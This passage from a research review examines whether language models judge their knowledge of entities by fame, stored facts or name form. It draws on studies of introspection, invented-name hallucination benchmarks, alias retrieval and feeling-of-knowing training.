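| NameRank | 0.53–0.61 |
| The model's own answer scores, for entities it knows | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| The other two models' rankings | 0.90–0.91 |

The models' rankings agreed closely with one another, moderately with fame as measured by NameRank, and hardly at all with how well each model had answered questions about the entities. Li and Shi conclude that the models draw on a shared impression of fame instead of examining their own knowledge.

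They also report that the average of the three rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with NameRank, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Averaging helps most when rankings contain different errors, but rankings that agree at 0.90 must share most of their errors. The average of these three should have a correlation of only about

0.57 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.90) / 3] ≈ 0.59

where 0.57 is the mean of the three separate correlations. The higher figure may come from a different selection of entities or a different calculation. For the question of what a single model reports, the separate correlations are the better guide.

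### Why the near-zero correlation is weak evidence

The near-zero correlation covers only entities that the model had already shown it knew. Leaving out the unknown entities narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation. For example, keeping only cases in which one measure varies half as much lowers a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.35. Each score also comes from a single reply, which adds noise that would lower the correlation further.

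These problems do not fully explain the result, because fame still predicted the models' choices when both entities counted as known. In such pairs, when the NameRank scores differed by at least 0.15, the models chose the more widely recognised entity 81–82% of the time, excluding ties and "neither" answers.

A more serious problem is how the researchers scored the models' knowledge. NameRank's yes/no verdict doesn't measure how much a model knows, so they used a separate score for how much of the reference text a reply covered and how accurately. A model might know fifty facts about a famous scientist and score badly because it mentions five that the reference text omits, but it could score well on an obscure engineer whose reference text contains little more than a job title and an employer.

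The models' choices matched the order of these scores 34–40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Li and Shi acknowledge that the scores do not measure depth of knowledge across different entities. In that case, a near-zero correlation with the scores cannot show that a model's choices don't depend on how much it has stored about an entity.

Models learn more about entities that people often write about, so an entity's fame may even be a better guide to what a model knows about it than a single reply from that model. If so, a model that accurately reported its own knowledge would rank entities largely by fame. Its reports would also agree with those of other companies' models, which probably learned from much of the same text.

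*Masked by Consensus* (2026) identifies a similar problem in research on whether models can tell when their answers are correct. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a second model can often predict the first one's mistakes. This agreement can hide any private knowledge the first model has about itself.

Another difficulty is that one group of entities in the NameRank study came with descriptions in the prompts, such as "a mathematician who received the Fields Medal in 2014". A model could infer from the description alone that this person is well known. If the comparisons included such descriptions, some of the apparent effect of fame may not have come from the names.

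### When fame and knowledge disagree

The most informative comparisons are those in which the model knows only the less famous entity, because it would choose that entity if it judged only by its own knowledge and the more famous one if it judged only by fame.

Li and Shi picked out pairs in which a model had shown that it knew only the less famous entity, as measured by NameRank score. The models chose the more famous entity in at most 9% of these pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the one it knew 65% of the time, and the other two models did so 36% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were "neither", which made up 35–64% of all answers, compared with 10–20% when the entity the model knew was also the more famous one.

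Fame rarely led a model to claim that it knew more about an entity it could say nothing about, which counts against the strictest version of the exposure account. But fame still seems to matter, since the models were less likely to claim knowledge of an entity when its rival was more famous. The simplest explanation is that they use both fame and what they can recall, and tend to abstain when the two conflict.

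However, the evidence is thin. There were only 26 such pairs for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude and 69 for Gemini. The unknown entity had to lead by only 0.05 in NameRank, or about two models out of 36, so it was not always much more famous. And because a single reply determined whether an entity counted as known, some of the "neither" answers may have been accurate.

### Fictional names in the comparison test

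The fictional entities in the test had plausible names and descriptions. Even so, in 684 comparisons between a fictional entity and a real one that the model knew, the model chose the fictional entity or called the two equal only once. When both entities were fictional, the models answered "neither" 95–100% of the time.

If the models claimed to know entities based only on how their names look, they should sometimes have picked an ordinary-looking fictional name over a stranger-looking real one. The results are good evidence against that explanation, at least for these three models. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a name's appearance matters when a model has little else to use, because most comparisons included a real entity that the model knew.

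The pairs of fictional entities are more relevant to that idea, but there were only 40 of them, and an explicit "neither" option makes it easier for models to abstain. The result also cannot separate the exposure and knowledge accounts, because an entity made up for the test has no fame and models have no stored facts about it.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

The knowledge account implies that a model's claims draw on information about itself. A common test is whether a model can report its own state better than a similar model can report it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran this test on 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using grammar and word prediction instead of names.

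They first measured which of two sentences each model found more probable:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model can examine its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's.

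A model's answers will fit its own probabilities better than those of a very different model, simply because the two learned different things. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins in their comparison, such as versions of the same model that started training from different random values. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match its twin's.

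They found no such advantage. On 294 sentence pairs about which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Models with more similar probabilities also matched each other's answers better, but a model matched its own answers no better than this similarity predicted. The result was the same when models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words. The models judged grammar accurately in both their answers and their probabilities, so they had apparently understood the questions.

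This makes it less likely that models base their claims to know a name on the name's probability, the simplest mechanism for the form account. It weakens the knowledge account less, because the probability of a sentence is different from a stored fact about an entity. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. The models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

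Song and colleagues were responding partly to *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Felix Binder and colleagues reported more positive results. Binder's team trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same examples. Song and colleagues argue that this advantage could reflect other differences between the models. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their own answers.

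*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and on examples of the other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is the study closest to claims about names, because it tested whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness from the question alone. The two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and also at predicting Llama's. Apparently, a general sense of which questions are hard was as useful as any private information a model had about itself. A general sense of which names are famous might likewise be enough for a model to make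 fairly accurate claims about what it knows.

These findings do not show that models lack private information about their knowledge, because such information gives neither model much of an advantage when two models know mostly the same things. *Masked by Consensus* compared predictors that used a model's own internal states with predictors that used another model's. Some models' internal states were better for predicting their own answers, but they were also better for predicting other models' answers, which suggests that they were more useful for prediction in general.

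### Models can estimate how familiar a word is

The exposure account requires models to have a general sense of how familiar a name is. The best evidence comes from ordinary words. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as a native speaker and rate the familiarity of 2,545 English words from 1 to 7. Their prompt defined a familiar word as one that people often see or hear and easily recognise.

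The model's ratings had correlations of 0.79 and 0.82 with two existing sets of human ratings, about the same as the correlation between the two human sets (0.80). After the model was trained on human ratings of 1,500 of the words, its correlations on the other 1,045 were about 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B's correlations were about 0.20 lower before training but came close to GPT-4o-mini's after the same training.

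The result also holds on a much larger scale. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports that Brysbaert and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate more than 400,000 words and phrases. Its ratings correlated with different sets of human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87. Including phrases makes the result more relevant to names, which often consist of several words.

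Models cannot estimate every property of words this well without training. *To Words and Beyond* (Clark, Arriaga and colleagues, 2026) asked several models how memorable English words are, and their answers were essentially unrelated to how well people remembered the words in tests. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people are also poor at judging what they will remember.

Conde and colleagues warn that a model may have seen some human familiarity ratings in training, because researchers publish them online. A more basic weakness of the familiarity results is that their prompt asked the model to answer as a person would. A model can estimate that most people know a word without reporting on its own knowledge. The results show that models have information about familiarity, but not that they use it when someone asks whether they know an entity.

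This sense of familiarity may depend partly on form. Before training on human ratings, a model gave fairly high scores to German words with small spelling mistakes, as long as the words were still recognisable. A misspelled word is usually much rarer than the correct one, so it should have scored low if the scores reflected exposure to the exact string. After training on 2,000 correctly spelled German words, the model rated the misspelled ones much lower.

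People's familiarity ratings depend on more than how often they have seen a word, since recognisable parts can make a rare word seem familiar. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* treats familiarity as a property of a word's form more than its meaning. If models judge names by a similar sense of familiarity, the form and exposure accounts may describe two influences on the same judgement.

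### Famous places that do not exist

Fictional entities let researchers separate how often a model has read about something from whether it exists. Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, does not exist, but models have probably read about it many times. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements about such fictional entities with statements about newly invented ones, such as the city of Eustapor. They built one set of invented statements with letter pairs about as common as those in the fictional statements, and a second set that followed the letter pairs of statements about real things.

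They placed 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of a prompt and asked whether a separate statement about the real world was true. They measured how often a model stopped accepting a true statement that it had accepted without the added text. They did not ask whether the models knew the entities. The table gives the median across 21 models.

| Statements placed in the prompt | True statements about cities no longer accepted | True word definitions no longer accepted |
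|---|---|---|
| Familiar fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Invented, letter pairs like fiction | 53% | 67% |
| Invented, letter pairs like real statements | 51% | 49% |

The invented statements disrupted the models' answers more than the familiar fictional ones did, though the difference was less clear for medical statements. On average, the models also assigned higher probabilities to the key words in the fictional statements than in the invented ones. These results suggest that models respond differently to names they have probably read about, even if the names refer to nothing real.

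Dies and colleagues could not count how often the names appeared in the models' training text, so they inferred exposure from the entities' place in popular culture. Matching letter pairs across groups also does not ensure that each invented name is as natural as each fictional one. For example, a tokenizer may split *Eustapor* into unusual pieces but keep *Bikini* and *Bottom* as common ones.

If a model says it knows Bikini Bottom, both the exposure and knowledge accounts can explain why. The name is famous, and the model can probably say who lives there. A test that counts every claim to know something non-existent as false would misclassify this answer, so it must use newly invented names rather than names from existing fiction.

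To separate exposure from knowledge, researchers need names that appear in training data with almost no information about the people who have them. The author names listed in the GPT-5 system card come close. They have been public since August 2025, but the models in Li and Shi's study with later training data recognised them no more often than earlier models did (4% compared with 5%). One appearance in a long list is very little exposure, though. A name that appears in thousands of schedules or film credits, with nothing else written about the person, would be a much better test.

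## Whether more plausible invented names draw more false claims

A model has no stored knowledge of a newly invented name and has never seen it before, so researchers can vary the name's form alone. The form account predicts that plausible names will draw more false claims. If they do, the other two accounts cannot easily explain the difference, unless the model confuses the name with something real or responds to parts of it that it has seen elsewhere.

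### A questionnaire with invented items

Psychologists have long used invented items to catch people who exaggerate what they know. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire in which people rate their familiarity with 150 names and terms from ten fields on a scale from 0 to 6. A fifth of the items are *foils*, invented to resemble the real ones. The physical sciences page lists *cholarine*, *ultra-lipid* and *plates of parallax* among real items such as *photon* and *plate tectonics*.

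A group of 137 students claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. A single person with these rates would have a d′ of 0.52 and a criterion of +0.41, so they would be cautious about claiming familiarity and not very good at telling real items from invented ones. In a second study, students who had noticed a warning about non-existent items claimed less familiarity than students who received no warning.

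Paulhus and colleagues also noticed that a false claim can come from real knowledge of something else, a problem that affects tests of language models too. People who have heard of chlorine may be drawn to the invented name *cholarine*, and some may take it for a typing error. People who have never heard of chlorine don't have that reason to accept it.

In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave the questionnaire twice to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model scored perfectly both times, so Speed dropped the test. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it was never strong evidence. The full questionnaire has only 30 foils, and a model that falsely claims to know one in ten invented items would still reject all 30 about 4% of the time. The foils were also 20 years old, and the published sample page identifies three of them as invented, so the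 model could have learned about them in training.

### How to invent 62,411 things

Jung and Gonen reduced both problems by generating a very large new set of names with a program. To invent technical terms, they took real ones from medicine, science and law and replaced half of the words in each with either other real words or blends of two words. For example, *nuclear chemistry* became *entermolecule chemistry*, in which *entermolecule* joins the start of *enteric* to the end of *macromolecule*. The program cut words at common prefixes and suffixes to make the blends look natural.

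For entities, they split the names of real events, creative works and places into common patterns, such as *Battle for*, and rarer, more specific words, such as *Wagner*. They then recombined these parts into names like *Battle for Wagner* and *Octave of Florian*. None of the categories includes people, so the results may not hold for a name like Wilson Brown.

This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared at least once. After they thinned out overused patterns, 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities remained. A later web search on a sample of 2,260 flagged 104 as real, but leaving these out barely changed the results.

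Two fluent English speakers rated some of the invented names alongside rare real ones. They found the invented names about as plausible as the real ones, but they agreed hardly more than chance would predict. They also found the invented entities noticeably less specific than real ones, which might make some of them easier for a model to reject.

### How often models accept them

Each model answered questions about whether a thing exists, what it means, when it began or happened, and where. Some of the existence questions asked directly whether the model had heard of the thing. Another model judged whether each reply abstained.

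For the six models that answered questions about all 62,411 names, the average rate of false answers was 16.2% for existence, 22.0% for dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for meaning. The rates differed very widely between models. The table gives the percentage of false answers for some of the models on a smaller set of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Entities: existence | Entities: meaning |
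|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 47.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 4.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 10.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026, rarely accepted that an invented term exists, but it explained more than 40% of the terms when asked what they meant. It did worse on these meaning questions than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Larger models were not reliably better either. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, about twice as many as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did.

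Jung and Gonen did not test the leading models of late 2026, which may make fewer false claims. They also noticed that consumer chatbots often search the web before they answer, which helps them abstain when the search finds nothing. A chatbot that searches is not judging from the name and its own memory alone.

### The effect of a plausible name

To find out which names draw the most false answers, Jung and Gonen asked seven open models four questions about each name. They then compared the share of false answers among the 28 replies for each name with several of the name's properties.

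| Property of the invented name | Rank correlation with false answers |
|---|---|
| Log-probability under a language model | 0.19 |
| Largest surprise at a word boundary | −0.20 |
| Similarity to the real concept it came from | 0.21 |
| Similarity between its words, measured with fastText | 0.11 |

Surprise at a word boundary measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprise = −log P(next word | earlier words)

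A word with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. In the invented term *levamisole dermatitis*, the word *dermatitis* has a high surprise if the model assigns it a low probability after the name of a drug.

All seven models tended to give more false answers about names that were more probable, ran together more smoothly, or resembled a real concept more closely. The fourth correlation is less convincing because it disappeared when the researchers used another measure of similarity between words.

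This is the best direct evidence that the form of an invented name matters, but a rank correlation of 0.2 is small. Squaring it gives 0.04, so the ranking of names by probability accounts for about 4% of the variation in their ranking by false answers. If the names were split into a more probable half and a less probable half, and the data were roughly bell-shaped, about 57% of the more probable names would draw more false answers than the median name, compared with 43% of the less probable ones. A name's plausibility would therefore only slightly improve a guess about how many false answers it draws.

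The true effect of a name's form could be larger. The program made all the names fairly plausible, and such a narrow range of plausibility usually lowers a correlation. Some models also gave nearly the same reply to every name. Llama 3.1 8B almost never invented a date and Gemma 3 12B usually did, so their replies to that question contain little information about which names seem familiar.

Two problems also weaken the result as evidence for the form account. Three of the four questions assume the thing exists, so the correlations mostly concern made-up answers, not claims of familiarity, and a plausible name may make an answer easier to invent. The properties overlap, since a name whose words run together smoothly tends to be more probable, so the three results are not independent confirmations.

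### Blended words and familiar phrases

People find pseudowords hard to reject when they resemble real words letter by letter, but none of these properties measures that resemblance. The closest test in the benchmark is a set of 302 single words that the program blended from medical vocabulary, such as *Clutterine*, *Airsicol* and *Convulorrhea*. *Clutterine*, for example, looks much like a drug name. The table compares the percentages of false answers about these words and about invented disease terms that combine real words, such as *hemophilia lymphoma*.

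| Model | Existence: blended words | Existence: disease terms | Meaning: blended words | Meaning: disease terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 18.2 | 7.6 | 38.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9 | 42.3 | 24.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.7 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.3 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.5 | 38.5 | 73.2 | 86.9 |

The blended words drew fewer false answers in every model, and on questions about meaning they drew fewer than any of the other four sets of terms. Plausible spelling was not enough to make models treat them as familiar. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models make little use of the letter patterns that guide people's judgements of pseudowords, as well as the version of the form account in which whole tokens and phrases matter more than letters.

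However, a model can work out a reasonable meaning for *hemophilia lymphoma* from its two words, even if the phrase is unfamiliar, but it can do much less with *Clutterine*. The words of a phrase help less in guessing when a term first appeared, and on those questions the blended words drew the fewest false answers of the five sets only in Mistral 7B. In both Gemma models, they drew more than the disease terms did.

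The ability to guess a meaning explains the difference on existence questions less easily, although a model might accept the phrase as a description of something possible, since a patient could have both hemophilia and lymphoma. The two sets also differ in subject and probably in number of tokens. The comparison is evidence against a strong effect of spelling, but it cannot rule out a weaker one. That would require comparing more and less wordlike blends of the same kind.

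In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made 8,000 names, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They then asked 13 models to describe these things and measured how often the replies treated them as real.

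All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the fully invented ones. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names and 19% of the fully invented ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which did best, accepted 11% and 2%. Every row of the paper's results shows this difference, although its discussion reverses it.

This is what the phrase-based form account predicts, because *lusitanica* is part of many real species names. But the subject may matter just as much. There are so many obscure species that an unfamiliar Latin name is quite likely to be real. A model can also easily give a vague description of a plant, while it has fewer safe guesses to make about a bookstore in a particular city. The models are also old, so the difference between the two kinds of name is more useful than the rates.

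### Answering about a similar real thing

When a model gives facts about an invented name, it may be answering about a similar real one, which Jung and Gonen call *silent substitution*. In one case, a model asked about *deathinducing excitation* described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins, without saying that it had switched terms. Taking *cholarine* for chlorine is the same kind of mistake. Such substitutions could explain why names that resemble real concepts draw more false answers.

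The researchers checked whether models replaced names with similar ones, using 72,320 replies from eight models to four questions about each of 2,260 names. In 3,656 replies, the model gave false information and never repeated the invented name exactly. Half of these (1,828) contained a string that differed from the name by at most about a fifth of its letters. That string appeared in the document collection in only 327 of those 1,828 cases.

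Counting all 327 replies as abstentions would lower the overall rate of false answers by just 0.45 percentage points. Some of the replies did not confuse the name with another concept. *Constantflow element*, for example, becomes a real term when a model adds a space. The researchers inspected 50 of the names involved and judged that the model had switched to a different concept for 20 and kept the same one for 25. They could not decide about the other five.

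The count of 327 covers only small changes in spelling, so it would miss a switch to a real concept with a very different name. Even if all 3,656 replies were substitutions, they would be only 5% of the total, while seven of the eight models gave false answers about 24% of the time on average. Substitution of this kind therefore can't explain most false answers. A model could still repeat the invented name and attach facts about a similar real thing to it, which this method would not detect.

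Such an error would be hard to assign to either the form account or the knowledge account. The name's resemblance to a real one would cause the mistake, but the model would then give stored facts about the wrong entity. A researcher could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had found the invented name familiar or had misread it.

Results from programming suggest that models often correct a name that is close to a real one. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models impossible requests. Some asked for code that uses a non-existent *package* (a package is a named piece of software that programmers download and reuse). On average, the models wrote code for 94% of the requests that named an invented JavaScript package, such as *dotenv-vault-lite*. When the name was a misspelling of a real package, they accepted the misspelling only 14% of the time.

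Misspelled names did not draw more false answers than invented ones, although they are closer in letters to real names, so spelling alone does not govern the answers. The models probably recognised the intended package and used that instead. Dasu and colleagues count this as correct, whereas Jung and Gonen count unannounced corrections as false answers, so the rates in the two studies are not comparable. The invented package names look ordinary, but the researchers didn't measure how plausible each one was. Their result suggests that ordinary-looking names draw false answers, but it doesn't show which property of the names is responsible.

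### Questions that take existence for granted

A model may also accept a question's assumption that something exists. For example, when asked where the invented *Delta Air train crash* had happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

The difference between existence and meaning questions suggests this effect is large. For GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort, the rate for terms rose from 4% to 55%. Both kinds of question used the same names, so the form of the names cannot explain the difference.

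The assumption of existence isn't the only cause, because questions about dates also imply that the subject exists, yet they drew fewer false answers than questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent answers more readily when many answers would be plausible. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They asked four models about 3,000 invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the head of a company.

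They first used real examples to measure how well a single formula converts a model's internal state for a subject into its state for the answer:

answer state ≈ W × subject state + b

*W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of them, and both are the same for every subject of a relation. The formula works well for the country of a landmark and less well for the head of a company. Where it works well, a model may be able to give a suitable answer even for a subject it knows nothing about. For example, one model placed the invented *Tedoso Hall* in the United States.

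The better the formula worked for a relation, the more often the models made up answers, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. When the researchers combined the models' results and controlled separately for length and for five ratings of how much the subjects looked like real entities, the correlation was still 0.67 to 0.70. The question therefore affects how often the models make up answers, and the look of the name does not seem to explain this effect.

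These correlations are much higher than the 0.2 for individual names, but Lu and colleagues compared averages over 200 subjects, which removes most of the random variation. The difference therefore does not show that questions matter several times as much as names. There were also only 15 relations, and a language model rated the names, so the ratings may not match how the tested models judged them.

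The tone of a request can also affect how often models make things up. In the programming study, requests presented as an example for internal documentation led to made-up code 64% of the time, compared with 43–44% for a casual question or a learner's question. The 95% interval for this difference is 8 to 34 percentage points. The study did not test the same package name in different wordings, so the documentation requests may simply have been harder. That is less likely because Dasu and colleagues found that the tones ranked in the same order after adjusting for the type of request.

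### A general readiness to refuse

Models also differ in how readily they decline questions in general. In the study by Bang and colleagues, models that accepted more mixed names usually accepted more fully invented ones too. The reported rank correlation implies that the two tests would put about 79% of model pairs in the same order. This consistency could equally come from a general policy on refusing or from a better sense of which names are real.

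Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the topic. The Gemma 2 models refused to give information about medicines, whether real or invented. If other models also tend to refuse such questions, this could partly explain why *Clutterine*, which looks like a drug name, drew few false answers.

To see whether models abstain selectively, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about real concepts. They called a concept common if it occurred at least 500 times in their document collection and rare if it occurred no more than 15 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four questions and two kinds of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts and at 0.31 with those for common ones.

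The models also abstained in similar ways when asked about invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else. In the typical model, about 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix for common concepts. When asked about common concepts, models more often accepted that the concept exists and said only that the question did not apply to it, for instance because it has no particular location.

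A uniform policy on refusing would not produce these differences between common and invented concepts. But the similarity between rare and invented concepts does not favour any of the three accounts, because models have few or no facts about either, have seldom or never seen their names, and would find the names about equally plausible. The correlation of 0.78 also compares whole groups of names, so it mainly reflects differences between models and between questions, and does not show that a model treats a particular rare name like a particular invented one.

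Dasu and colleagues tested more strictly whether models were overcautious. They made small edits to 91 of their impossible requests to make them solvable, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The models refused only one of the 1,547 edited requests, compared with 31% of the impossible ones. They were therefore highly selective in what they refused, although they missed most of the invented packages.

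A model can also write code with a package without claiming to know the package. In 19% of the replies that Dasu and colleagues counted as made up, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. This figure is approximate because people agreed with the automatic judge on only two thirds of such labels. A test that counts only made-up code would record all of these replies as false claims, including those in which the model had questioned whether the package was real.

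## What happens when only the name or only the knowledge changes

Invented names show only what a model does when it knows nothing about the entity. With real entities, researchers can also change the name while keeping the facts the same, or change what the model knows while keeping the question the same.

If a model judges whether it knows an entity only from stored facts, changing the entity's name should make no difference, but learning new facts should make the model claim to know the entity more often. If it judges only from the form of the name, only changing the name should affect its claims. On the exposure account, a model should claim to know an entity more often under a common name than under a rare one, and new facts should matter only because learning them also exposes the model to the name.

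The evidence so far comes from studies that compare models' factual answers under different names or ask models whether they can answer a particular question. These measures are related to whether a model claims to know an entity, but they are not quite the same.

### The same fact under different names

Wikipedia sends a reader who looks up *NYT* to the article on *The New York Times*. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* uses these redirects to build RedirectQA, a test of whether models can recall the same fact when the entity is named differently. It has 14,672 facts, such as a person's occupation or birthplace, and 15,888 pairs of questions. One question in each pair uses the title of the Wikipedia article, and the other uses an alternative name, an abbreviation, a spelling variant or a common error.

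Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly says that David Guetta is a DJ but says that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. It gives J. M. Coetzee's birthplace as Cape Town whether or not his initials have full stops. It calls the baseball player Stan Coveleski an actor when a question misspells his name as *Stan Covaleski*.

Across 13 models, spelling variants changed the fewest answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Alternative names and abbreviations changed the most, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms such as *NYT* were especially difficult. Long versions of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they keep some of the words that help a model find the fact.

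The researchers give exact counts for a preliminary test of Pythia-12B with 14,489 pairs of questions from an older dataset.

| | Right under the other name | Wrong under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the standard name | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| Wrong under the standard name | 608 | 6,775 |

The model answered 49% of the questions correctly under the standard name and 34% under the other name. It missed 40% of the questions it had answered correctly under the standard name when the other name was used. It also answered a few correctly only under the other name, though some of these may be lucky guesses.

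Ambiguity could explain some of the lost answers. RedirectQA includes surnames and given names on their own. The researchers removed names that exactly matched another entity's name in their database, but a surname can still refer to other people.

These results rule out the idea that a model can retrieve its stored facts about an entity equally well through any of the entity's names. Retrieval depends partly on the name used, and how well the model has connected that name to the person matters more than how wordlike the name looks. The form account's emphasis on wordlikeness does not explain the difference here, since *Jack Back* looks at least as ordinary as *David Guetta*.

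Changing the name an entity is given can also change what a model retrieves about it, which makes the effects of form and knowledge hard to separate. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether it knows David Guetta but no when asked about Jack Back, another name for the same person. The model may be judging by the name, but it could also be able to retrieve the fact through only one of the names. Che and Li's comparison of common names with rare aliases had the same difficulty, since the common names also raised accuracy. Comparing a model's claims with its knowledge therefore requires measuring both under the same name.

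### How often the name and the entity appear

For ten models with public training text, the researchers counted how often each entity appeared under all its names (*entity frequency*) and how often it appeared under the name in the question (*name frequency*). Common names usually belong to common entities, so the researchers used partial correlations, which test whether one frequency is still related to accuracy after removing whatever the other can predict. The table gives the results for two of the models.

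| Model and type of name | Entity frequency, controlling for name frequency | Name frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, standard names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other names | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, standard names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other names | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For the other names, entity frequency still predicted accuracy in all ten models, and name frequency in eight. A model is more likely to answer correctly about an entity under a rarely used name if people often write about that entity under another name. It can partly use what it learned under one name to answer questions that use another, so it does not store a separate set of facts for each name.

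The correlations are small, and even a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers also had to leave out names they never found in the training text, which removed most of the questions and all the rarest names.

Even so, both kinds of frequency are related to what a model can retrieve, so a correlation between either one and the model's claims of familiarity would not by itself favour the exposure account over the knowledge account.

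The researchers also asked Pythia-12B whether two names belong to the same entity, for example whether *NYT* is an initialism for *The New York Times*. It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, a d′ of only about 0.13. It accepted true pairs least often when one name was a common error (21%) and most often for alternative names and abbreviations (39%). Yet its factual answers were least consistent for alternative names and abbreviations, so recognizing that two names match seems to be separate from retrieving the same fact through both. Pythia-12B has no chat training and may be poor at yes/no questions, so the result is weak evidence about current chat models.

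### Teaching a model facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, changed what models know and checked whether their judgements kept up. They trained seven models to answer trivia questions. Before and after the training, they measured how many questions each model answered correctly, and asked it whether it could answer each one. They scored this judgement by the probability of "yes":

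score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The AUROC measures how well these scores separate questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The table's last column gives the AUROC after a further round of training, this time on the judgement itself.

| Model | Accuracy before → after learning facts | AUROC before | AUROC after learning facts | AUROC after also training the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
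| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Training on facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered AUROC in six. Qwen2.5-3B changed the most. Its accuracy rose by 12 points, while its AUROC fell by 0.220, to little better than chance. Before the training, it output "yes" for 32% of the questions it could answer and 8% of those it could not, a d′ of 0.94. Afterwards, it output "yes" slightly more often for questions it could not answer (18%) than for those it could (14%).

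The other falls were much smaller, and the two smallest models were already close to guessing. But in a separate set of runs, Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC fell by a similar amount and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 0.143, so the effect does not depend on one unusual result.

The errors moved in different directions. Qwen2.5-7B became more accurate but said less often that it could answer. The published rates imply that its yes answers fell from about 66% of all questions to 51%. The 14B and 32B models instead became more likely to say they could answer questions they got wrong.

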